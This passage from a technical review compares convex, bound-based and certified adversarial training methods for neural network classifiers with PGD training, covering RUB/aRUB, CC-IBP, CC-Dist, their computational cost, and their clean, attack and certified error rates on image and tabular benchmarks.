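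Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly bound the gap to the full programme. They argue that applying the theorem repeatedly shows the gap to be small, but if each of 20 further patterns has a 10% chance of helping, the probability that at least one helps could be as high as 88%. In practice, far fewer patterns seem to be enough. On 40 random points in the plane, the ordinary training loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns.

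The solution is therefore globally optimal only among networks that use the sampled patterns and have no unstable unit on any training ball. For this network, the programme's loss on each training example is the exact worst-case loss, so it is a valid certificate. The certificate does not extend to test inputs, because units may switch inside the balls around them. Certifying those inputs would require one of the bounds from the earlier sections.

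### Small experiments

Bai and colleagues tested the method on two CIFAR-10 classes, using 600 images, each shrunk to 147 values, and ε = 10, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They sampled 36 patterns, which allows at most 72 hidden units, and gave the networks trained by gradient descent the same width. The table shows averages over seven runs.

| Training | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Training objective |
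|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 20.4% | 54.4% | 0.315 |
| Ordinary, convex programme | 19.0% | 99.6% | 0.007 |
| PGD, gradient descent | 23.4% | 37.6% | 0.822 |
| Robust convex programme | 21.6% | 33.2% | 0.651 |

The robust programme reached a lower objective than PGD training even though it searched a smaller set of networks, so gradient descent must have stopped well short of the optimum. In the second row, minimising the ordinary loss almost perfectly produced a network with practically no robustness.

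The order of the objectives was reversed on Mammographic Masses, a medical data set with 581 training examples and five features, where the robust programme reached 0.97 and PGD training reached 0.70. The restriction may have mattered more here because so many balls in five dimensions leave little room for kinks. The robust programme still had a slightly lower error under PGD attack (24.3% against 26.0%) and took 38 seconds of processor time instead of 143. With a tiny radius of 0.005, it also had a lower clean error than the ordinary programme (17.0% against 20.6%), so the norm penalty also works as a regulariser.

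### Polynomial activations

*Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) avoids activation patterns by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic approximation, 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47. The margin is then a quadratic function of the perturbation. For perturbations in an ℓ2 ball, a dual with a single multiplier, like Singla and Feizi's, is exact even when this quadratic is not convex.

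For example, if the margin is 1 − δ² and ε = 0.2, adding μ(δ² − 0.04) with μ = 1 cancels the curvature and leaves 0.96, which is the minimum margin for |δ| ≤ 0.2, reached at δ = ±0.2. In general, a number is a lower bound on the margin over the ball exactly when some μ ≥ 0 makes a certain matrix positive semidefinite. The entries of that matrix are linear in the unknowns, so the training problem becomes a single semidefinite programme.

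This gives a stronger result than the ReLU version. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that the programme has the same optimum as the original adversarial training problem if the network is wide enough, and 2(d + 1) hidden units always suffice for d inputs. The proof covers binary classification with unit-length input weights and an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights. But the programme needs a semidefinite constraint with d + 1 rows for every training example, and they solved it exactly only on two small tabular data sets. On one of them, Wisconsin Breast Cancer, robust training cut the error under FGSM at ε = 0.9 to 23.6%, from 85.0% with ordinary convex training, and left the clean error at 0.7%. The comparison did not include PGD training.

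To reach larger networks, they kept most of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and retrained only its last two layers. For ReLUs, they replaced the pattern constraints with penalties. Standard software can handle these penalties, but they don't guarantee that the patterns hold. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error under attack fell from 83.0% to 60.0%, and the clean error rose from 6.0% to 8.0%.

This is weak evidence about the convex method's guarantee, because the guarantee's radius applies to the features entering the retrained layers, and nothing limits how far a small change in the pixels can move those features. The baseline had an attack error of 83.1%. It was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss changes little when they are perturbed. The ResNet-18 that Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained with PGD had an attack error of 51.9% at the same radius, though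 its clean error was about twice as high.

### Conjugates layer by layer

*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) gives up convexity in the weights to handle deeper networks. It applies conjugates to the ReLUs. The conjugate of max(0, a) is zero for slopes s between 0 and 1 and infinite otherwise, so max(0, a) is the largest value of s·a for s in that range.

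With one hidden layer, the margin is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant. A unit with a negative weight helps the adversary, who may as well choose its slope s along with δ. For a unit with a positive weight, the slope t is chosen to make the margin as large as possible. The smallest margin is therefore a minimum over δ and s of a maximum over t. For fixed s the expression is linear in δ and linear in t, so the minimisation over δ can move inside the maximisation over t without changing the value. The dual norm then eliminates δ:

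smallest margin = min over s of max over t of [ linearised margin at x − ε‖its gradient‖* ].

For the earlier network with two hidden units, where x = (0.6, 0.2) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, the expression in brackets is

0.85 + 0.8t − 0.4s − max(s, t).

The best t equals s, which leaves 0.85 − 0.6s. The minimum, 0.25 at s = 1, is the true smallest margin, whereas the triangle relaxation gives 0.01.

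In deeper networks the same steps run from the last layer down to the first, and each layer adds another minimum and maximum. The resulting nested formula gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but it is not always exact. Bertsimas and colleagues state that it is exact at any depth, but the derivation needs the set of values reaching each layer to be convex, which in general holds only for the first hidden layer. In Mao and colleagues' example of a layer that can never output the midpoint (1, 1), the formula gives a smallest margin of 0, although the true smallest margin is at least 1.

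The formula is also too hard to evaluate directly. Even with one hidden layer, maximising over t leaves an expression that is concave in s. Its minimum therefore lies at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1, and a layer of h units has 2ʰ corners.

### The bound and its cheaper approximation

Bertsimas and colleagues get a tractable bound, RUB, by fixing t before the adversary chooses s. This can only lower the margin, so the bound is valid for any t between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer, RUB replaces each ReLU that adds to the margin with a line of slope t through the origin and leaves each ReLU that subtracts from the margin unchanged. The resulting function is concave in δ, so its minimum over the ball is at a corner.

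In 784 dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball has about 10²³⁶ corners, while an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, has only 1,568. Each corner of the ℓ1 ball changes a single pixel by ε. RUB evaluates every corner of the ball, so it covers only ℓ1 adversaries. The table shows this calculation for the two-unit network with an ℓ1 radius of 0.5.

| Corner | True margin | Bound, t = 0 | Bound, t = 0.5 | Bound, t = 1 |
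|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.2) | 1.25 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 2.15 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| (0.6, −0.3) | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Smallest | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Bertsimas and colleagues set t to 1 for units that are active at x and to 0 for the rest, which is exact here.

For deeper networks, RUB carries two numbers for each unit: U, which is at least the unit's input a, and D, which is at least −a. In the first layer U = a and D = −a. If W⁺ holds the positive weights of the next layer and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, the update is

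U ← W⁺max(0, U) + W⁻(tD) + b, and D ← W⁻max(0, U) + W⁺(tD) − b.

The result is exact at a corner where every unit is in the same state as at x. Where a unit has switched, U and −D differ, and later layers multiply the difference by the absolute values of their weights, as interval arithmetic does. The bound should therefore get looser as the depth or the radius increases.

The approximation, aRUB, fixes both s and t according to which units are active at x. This replaces each margin with its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its gradient there. It works for any norm and needs only one gradient per rival class. But the adversary chooses s, so fixing it can overestimate the margin, and aRUB is therefore not a true bound. The pattern constraints in the convex programme prevent this error. Bertsimas and colleagues compared the aRUB loss with the loss PGD found during training on 46 tabular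 data sets. For ℓ∞ attacks, the aRUB loss was higher in 99% of checks at ε = 0.01 but in only 79% at ε = 1. Since PGD can miss the worst case, aRUB may exceed the true worst-case loss less often than this.

### RUB and aRUB against PGD training

The main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each on the tabular data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks and chose the settings for each method and test radius on validation data. The table gives errors for ℓ1 adversaries. The certified errors of both sets of networks come from the RUB bound.

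| Data set | ℓ1 radius | RUB, attack error | PGD training, attack error | RUB, certified error | PGD training, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.8 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | 14 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 10.2% | 84.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.8 | 12.1% | 12.9% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.8% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 62.6% |
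| CIFAR-10 | 27.71 | 57.4% | 56.5% | 67.2% | 86.0% |

The settings were chosen separately for the attack and certified errors, so the two can come from different networks, and the first certified error can be slightly below the attack error. RUB's certificates are much better at the larger radii, but its attack errors are about the same as those of PGD training, which used ℓ∞ attacks, not ℓ1. The smallest radii are a mild test, because even ordinary training had a certified error of only 6.1% on MNIST at radius 2.8.

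Against ℓ∞ attacks, aRUB matched PGD training only at small radii. On MNIST, both had an attack error of 3.0% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 the error was 10.0% for aRUB and 6.8% for PGD training. One would expect this gap because aRUB relies on a linear approximation, which is less accurate at larger radii.

Bertsimas and colleagues also report that RUB is much more robust than the other methods at large radii, but the evidence for this is poor. On Fashion-MNIST, RUB had an attack error of 62% at an ℓ∞ radius of 5, against 81% for PGD training. They scaled pixels to between 0 and 1 or standardised them, and on either scale an adversary with that radius can turn practically any image into any other. With ten equally common classes, every classifier therefore has a true worst-case error of at least about 90%, so the attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. The tabular results at a radius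 of 10 have a similar problem, since the features were standardised and 10 standard deviations cover nearly all the data.

The number of corners limits RUB to small inputs or small networks. On the tabular data, RUB processed 65 batches a second, compared with 4.5 for PGD training, but on images it processed only 4.8, compared with 3.7 for PGD training. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the theory to convolutions and max-pooling but left the computation for future work because of the memory it would need. They did train a small convolutional network with aRUB. On CIFAR-10, under ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, its error was 39.7% with the ℓ1 version of aRUB and 40.0% with PGD training. Neither network had a certificate.

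## Computational cost and accuracy beside standard adversarial training

Reported training times for robust networks range from 20 minutes to several days, but they come from different graphics cards, networks and numbers of epochs. The algorithms are easier to compare by counting passes. A pass sends one vector through the network, forwards or backwards, and the counts below are per training example per weight update.

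### Counting passes

Ordinary training takes two passes per update, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute its gradient. Each attack step adds two more, so PGD training with K steps takes 2K + 2 passes and single-step FGSM training takes 4. The transport penalty changes the search objective but adds no passes. DALE takes 2K + 4 because its update also includes the loss on the unperturbed input.

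IBP carries a centre and a half-width for every unit, which takes the equivalent of two forward passes, and backpropagates through both. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that this representation needs two multiplications per linear layer, whereas carrying the lower and upper limits directly needs four. A method that adds a K-step attack to the intervals, such as MTL-IBP, takes 2K + 6 passes.

Predictor-verifier training needs one forward pass to compute the activations and two to compute the intervals. If each of the nine incorrect classes has its own multipliers, evaluating g(λ) takes nine more passes through the transposed weights. Computing gradients doubles the total to 24 passes. This count excludes the verifier network, whose fully connected layers can need as much arithmetic as a small convolutional classifier.

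The exact dual network computation passes one vector through the network for each input dimension and each unstable unit, so the computation can grow quadratically. With r random projections and H hidden layers, r + H(r + 1) vectors are enough. Differentiating the bound passes the vectors back through the network. The table gives each count. Where a count depends on network size, it uses the small MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 4,804 units in three hidden layers.

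| Training method | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 |
| FGSM | 4 | 4 |
| IBP | 4 | 4 |
| Intervals with a K-step attack | 2K + 6 | 8 for K = 1 |
| PGD or transport penalty | 2K + 2 | 82 for K = 40 |
| DALE | 2K + 4 | 24 for K = 10 |
| Predictor-verifier | 24, plus the verifier | 24, plus the verifier |
| Dual network, r projections | up to 2(r + H(r + 1)) | 86 for r = 10, 406 for r = 50 |
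| Exact dual network | 2 × (inputs + unstable units) | 1,568 to 11,176 |

With 10 projections, the dual network needs about as many passes as the 40-step PGD training that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. The exact version needs at least 19 times as many, even if every unit is stable.

The semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues does not fit this unit, because its bound doesn't depend on the input and each update needs nine eigenvectors whatever the batch size. An eigenvector solver repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix M, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass. If each eigenvector took 30 multiplications, the nine would take 540 passes, or 5.4 per example in a batch of 100. Without the dual, training would have to solve the semidefinite programmes directly, and in 2018 solving them for a single trained model took about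 8 hours.

### What the extra passes buy

On an untrained network, the bounds that take more computation are far tighter. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units at ε = 0.05. One of its outputs varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, and their relaxation came close to that range. Interval arithmetic gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times too wide. They concluded that interval bounds were of little use for robust classification.

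Training removes most of that advantage. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the certified errors reported earlier for the exact dual network, 50 projections, learned multipliers and intervals alone all lie between 4.4% and 5.0%. The networks trained with multipliers and intervals had a slightly different design, so the small differences mean little. The most computationally intensive of these methods can need almost 2,800 times as many passes as the least intensive, but it certifies only about half a percentage point more of the images.

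### Measured training times

| Method | Year and graphics card | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dual network | 2018, Titan X | MNIST, 100 epochs | 5 hours |
| 50 projections, small network | 2018, card not stated | MNIST, 60 epochs | 1.2 hours |
| 50 projections, residual network | 2018, card not stated | MNIST, 60 epochs | 36 hours |
| Predictor-verifier | 2018, Titan Xp | MNIST, 90 epochs | 20 minutes |
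| PGD, 10 steps | 2026, RTX 8000 | CIFAR-10, 30 epochs | 37 minutes |
| CC-IBP, ε = 2/255 | 2026, RTX 8000 | CIFAR-10, 160 epochs | 4.4 hours |
| CC-IBP, ε = 8/255 | 2026, RTX 8000 | CIFAR-10, 260 epochs | 4.4 hours |

Wong and Kolter say the exact method is two to three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training. Counting passes gives a factor of 784 to 5,588. This estimate is too high partly because a vector that starts at a hidden unit travels only through the layers above it, and partly because graphics cards process many vectors at once more efficiently than a few.

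For the same reasons, random projections saved less time on the small network than one would expect from the count. An epoch took 180 seconds with the exact bound and 74 seconds with 50 projections, though these times can be compared only if the two graphics cards were similar. With 10 projections, Wong and colleagues needed less than a minute per epoch and less than 700 MB of memory on a GTX 1080 Ti, whereas the exact method had needed gigabytes.

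The saving is much greater in large networks. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory on a Titan X at a little over 50,000 hidden units. The projections handled 4.2 million units in 0.96 seconds.

Time per epoch still rises quickly with the size of the network, as these figures for 50 projections show.

| Network | MNIST, hidden units | MNIST, seconds per epoch | CIFAR-10, hidden units | CIFAR-10, seconds per epoch |
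|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,804 | 74 | 6,244 | 48 |
| Large | 28,064 | 667 | 62,464 | 466 |
| Residual | 82,536 | 2,174 | 107,496 | 1,685 |

On CIFAR-10, the large network has ten times as many units as the small one and takes about ten times as long, as expected if time grows linearly with the number of units. The residual network has only 1.7 times as many units as the large one but takes 3.6 times as long. Depth is a likely reason, since each extra hidden layer adds r + 1 vectors.

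Predictor-verifier training matched Wong and Kolter's certified error on MNIST after 6 minutes and reached its own best result after 20. Dvijotham and colleagues estimate that it was about 25 times faster than Wong and Kolter's method, after allowing for their own better graphics card.

Sinha and colleagues report that training with the transport penalty takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, which corresponds to a search of 4 to 9 steps. At ten steps, DALE needs only 9% more passes than PGD training, but its epochs took 47% longer.

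### Why certified training now takes longer

De Palma timed PGD training and certified training on the same GPU with the same seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, CC-IBP took about seven times as long as PGD training, mostly because it ran for more epochs. Dividing total training time by the number of epochs gives 74 seconds per epoch for ten-step PGD, 98 for CC-IBP at 2/255 and 62 for CC-IBP at 8/255.

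The two CC-IBP figures differ because the attack takes eight steps at the smaller radius and one at the larger. Each extra step adds about 5 seconds to an epoch. Subtracting the time for the attack and an ordinary update leaves roughly 34 seconds for computing the intervals, which is as long as six or seven attack steps take, rather than the two expected from the pass count. The 34-second estimate is rough because certified training also includes an extra penalty in its early epochs, but it suggests that counting passes understates how long interval methods take.

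The long schedules are harder to avoid than the computation per epoch. Certified training has to raise the radius gradually, and on CIFAR-10 this phase alone lasts 80 epochs, more than twice as many as in the entire PGD run.

CC-Dist adds a PGD-trained teacher and an extra penalty. Together they lengthen training by only about 17% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but by almost 70% on TinyImageNet, because the best teacher there needs 100 epochs instead of 30.

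Choosing the settings can take far more computing time than any single run. At four to five hours each, the 300 trials that Kaulen and colleagues ran for each method would take more than 1,000 hours on one card.

### Certifying the finished network

Computing the certificates takes additional time after training, and how much depends on the verifier. The semidefinite and predictor-verifier bounds take milliseconds per image, but branch and bound, which recent work relies on, is much slower. De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per image and estimated the total for each test set from the first 500 images.

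| Data set and radius | PGD training | CC-IBP training | CC-IBP verification | CC-Dist verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 9.6 hours | 14.6 hours | 45 hours | 77 hours |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 30 hours | 86 hours | 217 hours | 336 hours |

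Verifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes several times as long as training the network at 2/255, but less time than training at 8/255. This is probably largely because the weight on the interval bound rises from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255, which lets bounds that are quick to compute settle more of the images. The network also misclassifies almost half of the clean images at 8/255, and those need no verification.

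CC-Dist certifies more images than CC-IBP at 2/255, but verification takes about 55% longer.

Verification takes a long time when researchers compare many networks. For the CIFAR-10 configurations at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying MTL-IBP and 1,585 verifying SABR. With a shorter time limit of 100 seconds per image, they identified the same configurations in 208 and 227 hours. These totals are six to seven times smaller, which is less than the saving of more than an order of magnitude that they describe.

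### Accuracy on the same architecture

The fairest accuracy comparison also comes from De Palma, whose CC-Dist students have the same architecture as their PGD-trained teachers. De Palma measures the attack errors with AutoAttack. The teachers' certified errors cover only the first 500 test images because branch and bound is very slow on the teachers.

| Data set and radius | Training | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
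|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 11.8% | 26.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 18.5% | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 21.8% | 58.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 44.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 52.8% | 65.8% | 82.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 56.2% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | PGD | 59.7% | 74.7% | 100% |
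| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 71.8% | 82.1% | 86.0% |

Error rates measured on the 500-image samples can be misleading. On the small ImageNet images, the CC-Dist network had a certified error of 94.4% on the first 500 images and 86.0% on the full set, so the sample was unusually hard.

PGD training has lower clean and attack errors in every case. Its certified errors are very high, but much of this is probably due to the verifier, since semidefinite verifiers have done far better on other adversarially trained networks.

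A user choosing between the two methods has to compare the attack error after PGD training with the certified error after certified training. The difference is the increase in attack error from replacing PGD training with certified training, plus the gap between the certified network's attack error and its certified error. Loose certification can account for at most this second part.

| Data set and radius | Whole gap | Loose certification, at most | Higher attack error |
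|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.7 points | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.1 points | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 6.3 points | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 11.4 points | 3.9 | 7.5 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a perfect verifier might close about 70% of the gap. At 8/255 it could close only about 20%, and the rest is a real loss of accuracy under attack. These shares are approximate because AutoAttack may miss adversarial examples on either network.

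Certified training lowers accuracy on clean images even more at 8/255, where it doubles the error. Many of the additional errors are on images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies under attack. Misclassifying these images does not raise the worst-case error, which helps explain why the two networks' error rates are much closer under attack.

### Larger and different networks

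Comparing the two methods on the same architecture favours certified training, because adversarial training benefits from larger networks, which are often harder to certify. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual network trained with PGD had a clean error of 49.1% and a PGD attack error of 60.0%, compared with 52.8% and 63.9% for the seven-layer network, although the residual network trained for less than a third as many epochs. Using the larger network as the teacher did not improve the certified student.

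When De Palma trained the residual network itself with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified error was 46.4%, compared with 35.4% for the seven-layer network. Part of the difference comes from the verifier, because the branch-and-bound software did not support the residual network and De Palma had to use the weaker CROWN bound instead. But the residual network's clean error was also higher, at 26.0%.

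At 8/255, the ResNet-18 that Robey, Latorre and colleagues trained with PGD had an APGD error about nine points lower than CC-Dist's certified error, although APGD is only one of the attacks in AutoAttack. De Palma notes that the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than the best adversarially trained ones, so the gaps above, which compare networks with the same architecture, probably understate the difference between the best networks of each kind.

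SortNet, which uses a different architecture, has a certified error of 59.6% at 8/255, almost the same as the PGD-trained seven-layer network's 58.4% error under attack. A user who switched to SortNet could therefore have a proof of robustness, rather than only resistance to known attacks, at nearly the same error rate, but the clean error would rise from 21.8% to 45.2%.

### When each approach makes sense

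The argument for PGD training in most uses is that attacks are rare. Even if an unknown attack could break every image for the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, the CC-Dist guarantee would give a lower average error only if the adversary attacked more than 9% of the inputs at 2/255, or more than 39% at 8/255.

If the adversary attacks every input, which network does better depends on how many successful attacks AutoAttack misses. At 2/255, a better attack would have to break another 8.7% of the images before the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell below what CC-Dist guarantees. The stronger versions of PGD described earlier raised the error of PGD-trained networks by only about two to four percentage points.

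Averages are the wrong measure where a single failure could do serious harm. Wong and Kolter argued for certificates on these grounds, pointing out that attackers had broken many of the defences at a leading 2018 conference before its review period ended. PGD training has held up much better than those defences, but it offers no proof of robustness. Certified training is most attractive when the perturbation radius is small, because it then lowers accuracy by only a few points.

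The guarantee also has to match the threat. A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover rotations or the specially made glasses that have fooled face recognition software. De Palma adds that high certified accuracy on a test set does not guarantee robustness after a strong shift in the data. The transport penalty is better suited to such shifts and takes about as much computation as PGD training. DALE suits a user who can state an acceptable loss on clean data but does not need a proof of robustness.

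Some applications need a certificate for each new input as it arrives, and branch and bound is far too slow for that. Training mainly on interval bounds makes more sense there, even if it raises the clean error, because checking an input then takes the equivalent of two forward passes. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to move in this direction and judge methods by how much they can certify with little computation, instead of by the few extra images that a longer time limit adds.
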